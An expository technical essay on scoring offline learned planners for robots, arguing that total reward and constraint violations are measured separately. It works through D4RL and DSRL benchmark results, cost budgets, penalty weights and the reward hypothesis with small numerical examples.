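# Judging learned offline planners on reward and constraint satisfaction separately

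## What an offline planner produces and what is asked of it

An offline planner is a model that learns from recordings of a machine at work, such as a robot arm, a walking robot or a car, and then proposes what the machine should do next. Each recording is a trajectory, a sequence of states (positions, speeds, joint angles) and actions (forces, torques, steering commands). After training, the planner takes the current state as input and generates a new trajectory, the plan, for a controller to follow. The trajectory the machine actually follows is the executed run, which can differ from the plan.

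Researchers mostly score these planners by total reward, the sum of the numbers that a task's designers assign to each step of a run. A high total does not show whether the machine hit something, whether its motors could deliver the planned forces, or whether the planned motion was physically possible, so each of these needs a separate measure.

For example, suppose a point mass has to cross a room without touching a round pillar. It starts at rest at (0, 0), and its target is nine metres away at (9, 0). The pillar has a radius of 1.2 metres and stands between them, centred at (5, 0). The state is the mass's position and velocity. The controller sets the action once a second. The action is an acceleration of up to 1 metre per second squared forwards or backwards, and up to the same amount sideways. The reward is −1 for every second until the mass reaches the target, so faster crossings score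 higher.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

In most reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. An offline learner cannot try out actions. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that papers from 2026 still use, describes a learner that receives a fixed set of recorded transitions, does not know the policy that produced them, and has no further access to the system.

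Learning from recordings is appealing wherever a failed trial means a crash, but nothing corrects a wrong guess about an action that the recordings never show. Yuan Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* that estimation errors can compound once a policy moves away from the recorded behaviour, and that performance on long tasks can then drop sharply.

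D4RL's Maze2D task is similar to the point mass. A ball has to reach a fixed goal in a maze, and the recordings show a hand-built controller steering it between randomly chosen goals. The dataset has one to four million steps, depending on the maze. Any single recording may not contain the whole route needed in the test. A planner with one run from A to B and another from B to C has to join the two to get from A to C, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. The join is a likely place for a plan to go wrong, because two recordings may pass through the same spot at different speeds.

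Only the training is offline. To score the finished planner, the evaluator runs it in a simulator. Fu and colleagues chose simulation because estimating a policy's score from recordings alone was not yet reliable enough.

### Return and normalised return

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, R = r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T). Training objectives often shrink later rewards by a discount factor. D4RL's published score does not: *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a normalised, undiscounted average. Raw returns depend on the units of the reward, so the benchmark rescales them between two reference values for the task:

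normalised return = 100 × (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

Here R is the planner's average return, R_random is the average return of an agent that chooses actions uniformly at random, and R_expert is the average return of a reference expert. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, R_random is −280.18 and R_expert is 12,135.0. A planner with an average return of 5,000 therefore scores 100 × 5,280.18 / 12,415.18, or about 42.5.

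The meaning of a score of 100 depends on the task. In Maze2D, it is the score of the hand-built controller that made the recordings. In HalfCheetah, it is the score of a policy trained by ordinary trial and error. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks the maze, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. A planner can therefore score above 100 on some tasks. Diffuser, the planner introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022), scored between 113.9 and 123.0 on the three Maze2D mazes.

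A second benchmark, DSRL, anchors its normalized scores at the lowest and highest returns observed for each task (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The paper's formula multiplies by 100, but its results table puts the upper anchor at 1. Because DSRL and D4RL use different anchors, a 0.8 in that table is not equivalent to an 80 on D4RL, even after rescaling. The DSRL definition also doesn't require the run that set the upper anchor to have been safe.

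These are all achieved returns, which are measured by executing a plan. Planners also use a predicted return, which is the model's estimate for a plan that has not been executed yet. The planner chooses which plan to give the machine based on this estimate.

### From noise to a plan

Diffuser set the pattern that many later planners vary. It holds a plan as an array with one column per time step, each column containing a state and an action. During training, the program takes a stretch of recorded trajectory, adds random noise of a randomly chosen strength, and adjusts a neural network to predict the noise it added. In symbols, training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(τ_i, i)‖², where ε is the noise, τ_i the trajectory at noise level i and ε_θ the network's prediction. A network that can separate noise from trajectory can also turn pure noise into a trajectory, a little at a time. The planning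 loop of Janner and colleagues runs like this:

1. Observe the current state and fill the whole array with random numbers.
2. Use the network to remove a little of the noise from every column at once.
3. Shift the result slightly in the direction that raises predicted return.
4. Overwrite the first state in the array with the state just observed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, execute the plan's first action, observe the new state and start again from noise.

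The network works on all time steps together and never simulates forward from one state to the next. Janner and colleagues count this as an advantage because prediction errors do not pile up along the plan as they do when a model predicts one step at a time. But the loop also never computes where an action would take the system, or compares a column with an obstacle or a motor's limit. The plans tend to resemble the recordings, which may help a great deal if the recordings are good, but this statistical tendency does not verify that any particular plan is feasible.

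Flow matching is closely related to diffusion and also turns noise into a plan, but along a smoother path. *SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) describes how training fits a velocity field v_θ that carries random arrays towards recorded trajectories. The planner then generates a plan by solving the differential equation dτ/dt = v_θ(τ, t) from t = 0, where τ is noise, to t = 1, where τ is the plan. The variable t tracks progress in generating the plan, not time within it. Holding the first state fixed at the machine's current state throughout generation makes the plan start there.

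#### Steering and selecting

Step 3 above is classifier guidance: a separate network predicts return, and its gradient nudges each round of denoising. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, do without the separate network in their planner, the Decision Diffuser. They supply the return as an extra input during training, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with that input and with a blank in its place. Generation combines the two predictions:

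ε̂ = ε_θ(τ, ∅) + ω × (ε_θ(τ, y) − ε_θ(τ, ∅))

where y is the desired return, ∅ the blank and ω the strength of the push. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the planner runs with y = 1. The name for this is classifier-free guidance.

A planner can also sample many plans without steering and keep the one with the highest predicted return. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Haofei Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 diffusion models to compare such choices and found that selection worked best overall. Steering did slightly better only in Franka Kitchen, a set of household tasks for a robot arm, where most of the recorded data is of middling quality. They hypothesize that selection works better when the data includes many near-expert runs. They acknowledge that they measured only total return, so the comparison does not show which method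 produces safer or more feasible plans.

Selecting a plan carries its own risk because, as Yuan Lu and colleagues point out, the scoring model rates how desirable a plan's future looks without explicitly testing whether the system can make the first few moves. They argue for scoring feasibility separately from value, because searching for high value favours plans the recordings don't cover, while feasibility requires staying close to the recordings.

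The planner in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (Balim, Li and Du, 2026) predicts a return and a constraint-violation cost for each candidate plan. It discards candidates whose predicted cost exceeds what remains of an allowance, then keeps the one with the highest predicted return. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. In the paper's benchmark tests, learned models make both predictions, so passing this check is weaker evidence that a plan stays within its allowance than an executed run would be.

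#### Executing and replanning

In its locomotion experiments, Diffuser runs closed loop, executing one action and then replanning from the state it actually reached. In Maze2D it runs open loop, generating one trajectory from start to goal and using it as the plan throughout. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) falls between these extremes. Its model predicts a long sequence of actions, the robot executes part of it, and the model predicts again.

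Computing time limits how often a machine can replan. According to *STEP* (2026), good action sequences typically need nearly 100 denoising steps. Chi and colleagues cut this to 10 at run time with a faster sampling method and got an answer in 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card. Balim and colleagues' planner took 0.583 seconds per action on a newer card in a test with 100 alternating steps. While the computer is busy, the machine must either wait or continue with an old plan, and any error in that plan goes uncorrected until the computation finishes.

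### States, actions or both

Planners differ in what the array contains. Diffuser's array holds both states and actions. The Decision Diffuser generates only states, and a second network, the inverse dynamics model, estimates the action that leads from one planned state to the next. Ajay and colleagues left actions out because they are often discrete and sequences of joint torques tend to be jagged and hard to predict.

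The evidence mostly favours generating states and inferring the actions from them. In experiments by Haofei Lu and colleagues, this design performed about as well as generating states and actions together in Maze2D, and much better in AntMaze and Kitchen, where the robots have more joints to control. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026), citing the original Decision Diffuser results, reports that the advantage holds in deterministic environments but that performance falls back to Diffuser's level as randomness increases.

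Diffusion Policy generates only actions, given what the robot currently observes. It doesn't predict future states, which makes generation faster. Haofei Lu and colleagues class it as a policy rather than a planner because it has no lookahead. Chi and colleagues got their best results when the actions were target positions, which leaves the motor commands to a lower-level controller.

A tester can't check a plan made only of states against the motors' limits until the inverse model has supplied the actions. If the plan contains only actions, the tester has to run them on the machine, in a simulator or through a learned model to find out whether it is safe. Skipped time steps also make a plan harder to check. Haofei Lu and colleagues found that planning only every few steps improved return in almost all cases, but such a plan doesn't show where the machine is between those steps, and its successive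 states are too far apart for a one-step check of the physics.

### Cost and the cost budget

The usual way to bring safety into the mathematics is to keep a second account beside reward. At each step the task records a cost, which is zero or positive and grows with constraint violations; in the example it could be 1 for every second that finds the mass inside the pillar. Writing C for the total cost of a run and κ for the cost budget, the highest total allowed, the problem becomes:

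maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

where E denotes the average over runs. This is a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Balim and colleagues state a version with several costs, each with its own budget.

To compare tasks, Liu and colleagues divide cost by budget:

normalised cost = (C + ε) / (κ + ε)

The small positive number ε prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. A value above 1 means the policy is over budget. When the budget is zero, such a value reliably shows only that a violation occurred, because its size depends mainly on ε. For example, one second in the pillar gives 11 if ε is 0.1 and 2 if ε is 1.

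A run can have a normalised cost below 1 and still contain violations. Balim and colleagues test their planner with budgets of 20, 40 and 80. At a budget of 40, a normalised cost of 0.9 corresponds to a cost of about 36. If each violating step adds 1 to the cost, a run that counts as safe can include about 36 steps in forbidden states. The constraint also applies to an average, so nine runs with no violations and one with a cost of ten times the budget satisfy it exactly. This may be acceptable if the cost measures wear on a gearbox, but surely not if it counts collisions with people.

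### Three requirements on every plan

A stricter formulation drops the budget and puts conditions on every step of every plan. Let s(k) and a(k) be the planned state and action at step k, H the number of steps, and f the function that gives the system's true next state. The three requirements, as Huang and colleagues state them, are:

- **Safety:** s(k) lies in the safe set S, for every k from 0 to H − 1.
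- **Admissibility:** a(k) lies in the admissible set A, for every k from 0 to H − 1.
- **Dynamic consistency:** s(k) = f(s(k − 1), a(k − 1)), for every k from 1 to H − 1.

For the point mass, S is the set of states in which the mass is inside the room and outside the pillar, and A is the set of accelerations between −1 and 1 in each direction. Each second, f adds the old velocity to the position and the acceleration to the velocity. The four plans below all keep the mass at (0, 0) for the first second and have the same forward accelerations, 1 in each of the first two seconds and 0 after that. They differ in what happens sideways.

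| Plan | Planned positions, seconds 2 to 6 | Sideways accelerations, seconds 0 to 4 | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (1, 0), (3, 0), (5, 0), (7, 0), (9, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Safety |
| Hard swerve | (1, 0), (3, 0), (5, 2), (7, 2), (9, 0) | 0, 0, 2, −2, −2 | Admissibility |
| Swerve with weak actions | (1, 0), (3, 0), (5, 2), (7, 2), (9, 0) | 0, 0, 1, −1, −1 | Dynamic consistency |
| Early turn | (1, 1), (3, 2), (5, 2), (7, 1), (9, 0) | 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 | Nothing |

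The straight line is consistent with the physics and within the motor's limits, but it goes through the centre of the pillar. The hard swerve stays well clear of the pillar and its states follow from its actions, but it needs twice the sideways acceleration that the mass can produce. In the third plan, every state is safe and every action is possible, but the actions would not produce those states. A sideways acceleration of 1 gives a sideways speed of 1 metre per second at second 3, where the plan has 2. If a controller applies those actions without correction, the mass is at (5, 1) at second 4, 20 centimetres inside the pillar. All four plans reach the target in six seconds, so all four have a predicted return of −6.

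A tester measures a safety failure by the distance into the forbidden region, an admissibility failure by the excess over the actuator's limit, and a dynamic consistency failure by the gap between the planned next state and the one that f gives. The last is the hardest to measure because f may be unknown. Huang and colleagues use a simulator where a good one exists and otherwise suggest learning f from the recordings, though the learned model's errors then affect the plan's consistency. The equation also assumes that a state and an action determine exactly one next state. This assumption fails on a slippery floor, where a tester has to check whether the planned state is likely.

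None of the three requirements is about completing the task. A plan that keeps the point mass at (0, 0) with zero acceleration satisfies all three but never crosses the room, so the evaluation still has to measure return.

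## Why a high return does not show that a plan is safe

A planner can break a constraint on every run and still earn an excellent return. This is harder to spot than a planner that never moves the point mass, which earns a poor return. An unsafe planner can earn a high return when the reward omits the constraint, when breaking the constraint increases the reward, when the recordings with the highest reward are unsafe, or when the planner chooses plans that its own scoring model has overrated.

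### Rewards that ignore the constraint or work against it

The point mass's reward counts only the seconds until it reaches the target, so the straight line through the pillar scores the same −6 as the early turn around it. A solid pillar would stop the mass and lower the return it achieved, but many constraints have no such physical effect. A robot that exceeds a speed limit or enters an area reserved for people keeps collecting reward as before.

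Now suppose the point mass has to keep to a speed limit of 1 metre per second. It needs at least ten seconds to cover the nine metres, so no crossing within the limit can return more than −10. The early turn reaches 2 metres per second and returns −6. In the pillar example, the safe and unsafe plans had the same return, but here the unsafe plan has the higher return, so a planner that gets better at maximising return will speed more.

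### The DSRL results of 2023

Liu and colleagues built DSRL because D4RL and similar datasets include rewards for performance but no explicit safety constraint. DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators: 21 in Safety-Gymnasium, where simple robots avoid hazards or obey speed limits; 8 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has similar tasks with shorter runs; and 9 in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The team trained several safe-learning algorithms under many cost budgets, pooled the recorded runs, and thinned out those with nearly the same reward and cost. More than 75,000 trajectories remained, with behavior ranging from cautious to reckless.

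The protocol trains each method for three budgets (20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere) and from three random starts, then runs each resulting policy for 20 episodes. Each published figure averages all 180 runs, so it combines results from different budgets. Most of the methods are policies rather than planners, but the same evaluation would apply to a planner's executed runs. Liu and colleagues prioritise compliance with the safety limit over reward, so they count a method with a normalised cost above 1 as unsafe whatever its return.

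In HalfCheetah-Velocity, the running robot from D4RL earns reward for moving forwards and a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The seven methods scored as follows:

| Method | How it learns | Normalised return | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | Estimates future reward and cost, and subtracts an adjustable penalty for cost | 1.05 | 18.21 |
| CDT | Predicts actions from a target return and a target cost | 1.00 | 0.01 |
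| BEAR-Lag | Adds the same kind of penalty to a different offline learner | 0.98 | 6.58 |
| BC-All | Copies all the recorded behaviour | 0.97 | 13.10 |
| BC-Safe | Copies only the recordings that kept within budget | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| COptiDICE | Reweights the recorded behaviour to respect the budget | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| CPQ | Penalises actions that look unsafe or unfamiliar | 0.29 | 0.74 |

BCQ-Lag had the highest return, but its cost was about 18 times the budget, so a reader who saw only the return column would choose an unsafe planner. Its score of 1.05 was above the highest return used to set the scale, but speeding gained it only 0.05 more than CDT, which almost never broke the limit.

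Methods with nearly equal returns can also have very different costs. On the speed-limit task for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, four methods had returns of 0.78 or 0.79, but their costs were 0.04, 0.06, 0.17 and 3.88. In PointCircle1, unsafe behaviour could earn a much higher return. A small robot in this task earns reward for circling and incurs cost for crossing boundaries that cut through the circle. The three highest returns were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.73, with costs of 5.51, 3.98 and 3.28, while the best return within budget was 0.59. A low return does not show that a method is safe either. On the same task, BCQ-Lag had a return of 0.54 and a cost of 2.38.

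### Tempting recordings

Liu and colleagues plot each recorded run as a point, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical. If the upper edge of the cloud of points rises to the right, the highest-reward runs are also the most dangerous. Liu and colleagues call these high-reward, high-cost runs tempting. Such runs can occur in ordinary data. For example, a delivery company's quickest trips may come from drivers who speed.

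To test the effect, the team deleted the higher-reward runs from the low-cost half of the range, so that almost all the remaining high-reward examples had high costs. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, methods trained on these data usually had high returns and high costs. When the team instead deleted the higher-reward runs from the high-cost half, costs tended to fall. The algorithms were the same in both cases, so a method's safety result depends partly on its training data.

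Errors in the recorded costs can do similar damage. Liu and colleagues relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost runs as having low cost and high reward, and several methods got much worse. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for example, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose.

A method can pick up unsafe behaviour without pursuing reward at all. Behaviour cloning trains a network to reproduce the recorded actions and uses neither reward nor cost. BC-All and BC-Safe differ only in which recordings they copy, which makes them a useful comparison:

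| Simulator | All data: return | All data: cost | Safe data only: return | Safe data only: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Cloning all the runs kept within budget on 7 of the 38 tasks, and cloning only the safe runs did so on 31. Using only the safe runs lowered return by an average of 0.12 in the first two simulators and 0.24 in MetaDrive, where the loss was more than half of the total. But it did not lower return on the Walker2d and Ant speed-limit tasks.

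BC-Safe went over budget in seven tasks, so a planner's safety should not be judged by its training data. In CarCircle2, its cost was 3.38 although every run it had copied was within budget. A cloned policy makes small mistakes, which can probably lead it into states where it has no safe example of how to leave.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also start by discarding the recorded runs that went over budget. They argue that a policy must first meet the cost limit, and that reward should only rank the policies that do. CDT takes a target for reward and a target for cost and handles them alike. If a user sets the cost target to the budget, the only relevant examples are the few runs whose cost was close to it. In a simplified driving task with a speed limit of 10, a model trained only on runs at the limit kept overcorrecting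 and often exceeded it. Su and colleagues instead relabel the safe runs so that they all start with a remaining cost equal to the budget. With a budget of 10, for example, they add 6 to the remaining-cost label at every step of a run that had a total cost of 4. The model can then learn from all the safe runs, and it met the limits on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks.

### Plans that the scoring model overrates

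Suppose a planner samples a batch of plans that would all earn the same return, and its scoring model predicts each return with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The scores are right on average, but the planner keeps the plan with the highest score, and the expected error in that score is about 1.5σ in a batch of 10, 2.2σ in a batch of 50 and 2.5σ in a batch of 100. Sampling more plans therefore raises the predicted return without changing the achieved return.

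Offline training makes this worse. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scoring model overestimates when a policy drifts away from the recorded states and actions. The errors are therefore concentrated in the unfamiliar plans that a search for high scores already favours.

For example, the point mass can travel at most six metres in its first four seconds, so a plan that puts it at the target after four seconds is impossible. But if the scoring model uses only the planned positions, it will predict a return of −4 for that plan, which is higher than the return of any plan the mass can carry out. Yuan Lu and colleagues designed their feasibility score to detect such plans.

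Predicted cost has the same weakness. When a planner filters its candidates by predicted cost, as Balim and colleagues' planner does, the unsafe plans that survive are the ones whose cost the model underestimated. On tasks where unsafe behavior earns more reward, one of these plans is likely to rank first. Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic results of BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ to errors of this kind. Underestimating future cost makes the penalty negligible, so the policy takes risks, while overestimating it makes the policy too cautious. They write that small biases in the estimates rarely affect overall performance in ordinary offline learning but matter when there is a safety threshold.

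### The same benchmark in November 2026

Newer methods do much better on safety. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested FOCAL on 26 of the DSRL tasks, and its average cost stayed within the limit on all of them.

FOCAL learns one model of future reward and another of future danger. The second estimates the worst violation that will still occur from a given state if the policy acts as safely as it can:

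V(s) = min over policies of (max over future steps of h)

where h is −1 at a step without cost and 25 at a step with cost. A state counts as feasible if V(s) is 0 or less, meaning that some policy can avoid every future violation. During training, recorded steps from feasible states push the policy towards higher return, and steps from infeasible states push it towards smaller violations. No step has to trade one against the other. At run time, FOCAL generates a batch of candidate actions (16 in one of the paper's tests), discards those that the danger model rejects and takes the one with the highest predicted return. If the model rejects them all, it takes the least dangerous.

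In HalfCheetah-Velocity, FOCAL had a return of 0.95 and a cost of 0. CDT's return and cost were 0.97 and 0.55, plain cloning's were 0.97 and 17.93, and BCQ-Lag's were 1.04 and 57.06. These costs are not comparable with those of 2023, because Keswani and colleagues set stricter limits of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two simulators. With a limit of 10, BCQ-Lag's 57.06 corresponds to a cost of about 571 per 1,000-step run, so the robot was speeding for more than half of the run. Under the 2023 limits, the same behaviour would have scored about 16.6, close to the 18.21 that Liu and colleagues reported.

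Return is still a poor guide to safety on the newer figures. In each simulator, the method with the highest average return was far over budget:

| Simulator | Highest average return | Cost of that method | FOCAL's return | FOCAL's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.61 (CDT) | 3.65 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.72 (cloning) | 10.58 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive | 0.63 (COptiDICE) | 10.26 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

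FISOR, a diffusion-based method from 2024, was the only other method to stay within the limit on every task. Its average returns were lower than FOCAL's in the first two simulators and almost the same in MetaDrive.

One of the paper's smaller experiments shows that safety can change substantially with little effect on return. FOCAL varies its candidate actions less when the current state looks dangerous. Keswani and colleagues compared this with a fixed amount of variation on CarGoal1, a task in which a car drives to a goal past hazards. The largest fixed amount gave a return of 0.62 and a cost of 1.63, which was over the limit. The adaptive version gave a return of 0.61 and a cost of 0.80, which was within it. The 0.01 difference in return would normally be dismissed as noise.

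FOCAL's record of staying within the cost limit is based on averages. On CarGoal2, its mean cost over three training runs was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Three costs between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation that large, so at least one of the three trained policies must have exceeded the limit. Keswani and colleagues also found that the danger model accepts some unsafe actions, and they state that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states.

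### Whether a penalty makes one number enough

The obvious objection is that all this is the fault of badly designed rewards. If violations matter, the designer should charge for them, and then a high total would mean good behaviour in every respect. The usual way to do this is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, from the return:

penalised return = R − λC

For example, suppose a machine can behave in three ways and its cost budget is 10. Reckless behaviour has a return of 10 and a cost of 30, moderate behaviour 5 and 10, and cautious behaviour 4 and 2. The moderate behaviour has the highest return of those within budget. The penalised returns are:

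| Penalty weight λ | Reckless (10, 30) | Moderate (5, 10) | Cautious (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 3/14 (about 0.214) | 3.57 | 2.86 | 3.57 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | −5.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

No weight λ gives the moderate behaviour the highest score. It outscores the reckless one only if 5 − 10λ > 10 − 30λ, which requires λ > 0.25, and it outscores the cautious one only if 5 − 10λ > 4 − 2λ, which requires λ < 0.125. As λ rises past 3/14, the highest-scoring behaviour changes directly from reckless to cautious.

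If the budget applies only to the average cost, the machine can get a higher average return than the moderate behaviour gives by mixing the other two. Choosing the reckless behaviour with probability 2/7 and the cautious behaviour with probability 5/7 gives an average cost of (2 × 30 + 5 × 2) / 7 = 10, which equals the budget, and an average return of (2 × 10 + 5 × 4) / 7, or about 5.7. But two runs in seven cost 30, three times the budget. Maximising the penalised return can't single out this mixture either. At λ = 3/14 the reckless and cautious behaviours tie, so every mixture of them has the same penalised return, including always choosing the reckless behaviour.

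#### Why the right weight does not give the right policy

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general problem. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy picks between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so the robot spends a third of its time in each place.

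Suppose weighted rewards replace the two requirements, so that the robot earns 1 for each step at the base and a region's weight for each step in that region. If both weights are below 1, the robot does best by returning to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot does best by staying in that region forever. If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same. No choice of weights makes the fair coin the only best policy.

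The theory also implies that the weighted problem and the constrained problem have the same optimal value. With the three behaviours, the best penalised return at λ = 3/14 is 3.57. Adding back λ times the budget, which is 2.14, gives about 5.7, the return of the best mixture. So solving the weighted problem with the right weight gives the highest return attainable within budget, but not how to attain it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties between behaviours at the right weight to be common. An unconstrained problem always has a best policy that involves no chance, but the best policy for a constrained problem often has to be random.

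They let the weight change while the machine operates. It rises when recent behaviour has fallen short of a requirement and falls when there is slack, so it keeps a record of past excess cost. In the three-behaviour example, suppose λ starts at 0, the planner chooses the behaviour with the best penalised return, and 0.01 × (C − 10) is added to λ after each run. The first two runs are reckless and take λ to 0.40. Three cautious runs then bring it down to 0.16, a reckless one raises it to 0.36, two cautious ones lower it to 0.20, and another reckless one returns it to 0.40. This cycle of seven runs, two of them reckless, then repeats. Under the theorem's assumptions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and the return comes close to the best possible. But the theorem covers only averages, and each reckless run still has a cost of 30.

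#### The best case for a single reward

Behind the objection lies the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They prove that a single reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

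- **Completeness:** for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not go round in circles.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B when the alternative is the same in both cases.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
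- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

A budget on average cost can break independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. The three behaviours also show this. The cautious behaviour is better than the reckless one, which is over budget. But a mixture with a 2/7 chance of reckless behaviour and cautious behaviour otherwise is within budget and returns 5.7. Replacing the reckless behaviour in that mixture with the cautious one lowers the return to 4, so the preference reverses and independence fails. Continuity fails too. The mixture is better than the moderate behaviour, which is better than the reckless one, but no gamble between the mixture and the reckless behaviour is exactly as good as the moderate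 one, because the mixture already uses the whole budget and any further chance of reckless behaviour would exceed it.

A defender of the single reward can object that the budget allows a reckless run, even one that ends in a collision, if enough other runs are cautious. A fixed penalty in the reward treats each run the same regardless of the others. Engineers also routinely trade safety against other aims. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Anyone who deploys such a taxi has decided, explicitly or not, how much safety to trade for the other two.

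This is a good argument against average budgets, but it assumes that an exchange rate exists. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the assumption explicit by pointing out that the reward hypothesis rules out goals with no common measure. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári makes the more practical point that the problems people want to solve are, more often than not, easiest to specify with several objectives.

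The defender's other reply is technical, and I think stronger.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. But a designer can add the cost so far to the state, which lets the reward depend on past costs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this and deducts a penalty from the reward when a run breaks the constraint. The method covers limits on average cost, on the probability of exceeding a budget, and on the average cost of the worst runs.

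If each run has a cost budget of 10 and exceeding it brings a single deduction of 6, the reckless behaviour scores 4, the moderate one 5 and the cautious one 4, so the moderate behaviour now ranks first. The failure in the table therefore comes from penalties that subtract the same amount for every unit of cost. A single reward that takes account of the running total can avoid it.

The size of the deduction still matters. If the reckless behaviour returned 12, it would again have the higher score, with 6 after the deduction. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) explains that Sootla and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by making the reward minus infinity once the budget runs out. That suits a designer who wants no violations at all, but it is useless as a test score, because a planner that goes over budget once in a thousand runs and one that does so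 every time both average minus infinity.

A single reward may therefore be enough to define what a planner should do, but a tester still has to measure how the planner behaved. An offline planner works with estimates of cost, and BCQ-Lag went 18 times over budget even though its training objective already included a penalty. Readers also cannot recover the return and cost from the penalised total alone. At λ = 0.2, a score of 4 could mean a return of 10 with a cost of 30, or a return of 4 with no cost. If both numbers are reported, readers can apply any weight or budget.

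## Measuring safety violations

Before testing a planner for safety, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a pass, what to record about each violation, and which cost budgets to try. The usual DSRL test adds up the cost of each run and averages the totals over all runs and budgets. This gives one number per task, but a planner can have a passing average and still go over budget in most of its runs, or whenever the budget is tight.

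### What has to hold

A safety requirement can take four forms. C and κ are again the cost of a run and the budget, and h(s) is a function that is positive in forbidden states and zero or negative everywhere else:

- **Within budget on average:** E[C] ≤ κ.
- **Within budget with a stated probability:** P(C ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the share of runs that may fail.
- **Within budget in every run:** C ≤ κ, without exception.
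- **No violation at any step:** h(s_t) ≤ 0 for every step t of every run.

A planner that meets the last requirement also meets the other three. The first requirement is much weaker because it limits only the average cost. With a budget of 10, a planner with a cost of 11 in nine runs out of ten and zero in the tenth averages 9.9, so it passes even though 90% of its runs are over budget. Limiting the average does limit how common very bad runs can be. Because costs are never negative, at most one run in a hundred can have a cost of a hundred times the budget or more.

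A reported violation probability has to specify its unit, such as per step or per run, because a small risk per step can be a large risk per run. If a planner has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, independently of the other steps, about 63% of its 1,000-step runs will contain at least one violation (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63).

The last two forms cover every run the planner could make, but a test samples only some of them. Testing can therefore refute such a claim with one bad run but can never prove it. After a hundred clean runs, the planner could still violate the constraint in about 3% of runs.

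### The case against average budgets

FISOR, which stayed within the limit on every task in FOCAL's comparison, grew out of objections to the average form of the constraint. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that, to their knowledge, all earlier safe offline methods had used this form. They call it a soft constraint and consider it unacceptable where safety is critical, since any budget above zero permits some violations. Someone also has to choose the budget, and the best choice varies from task to task. In their tests, lowering the limit sometimes raised a method's final cost. They also object that the usual methods learn the policy and its estimates of reward and cost together, so a small error in one spreads to the others.

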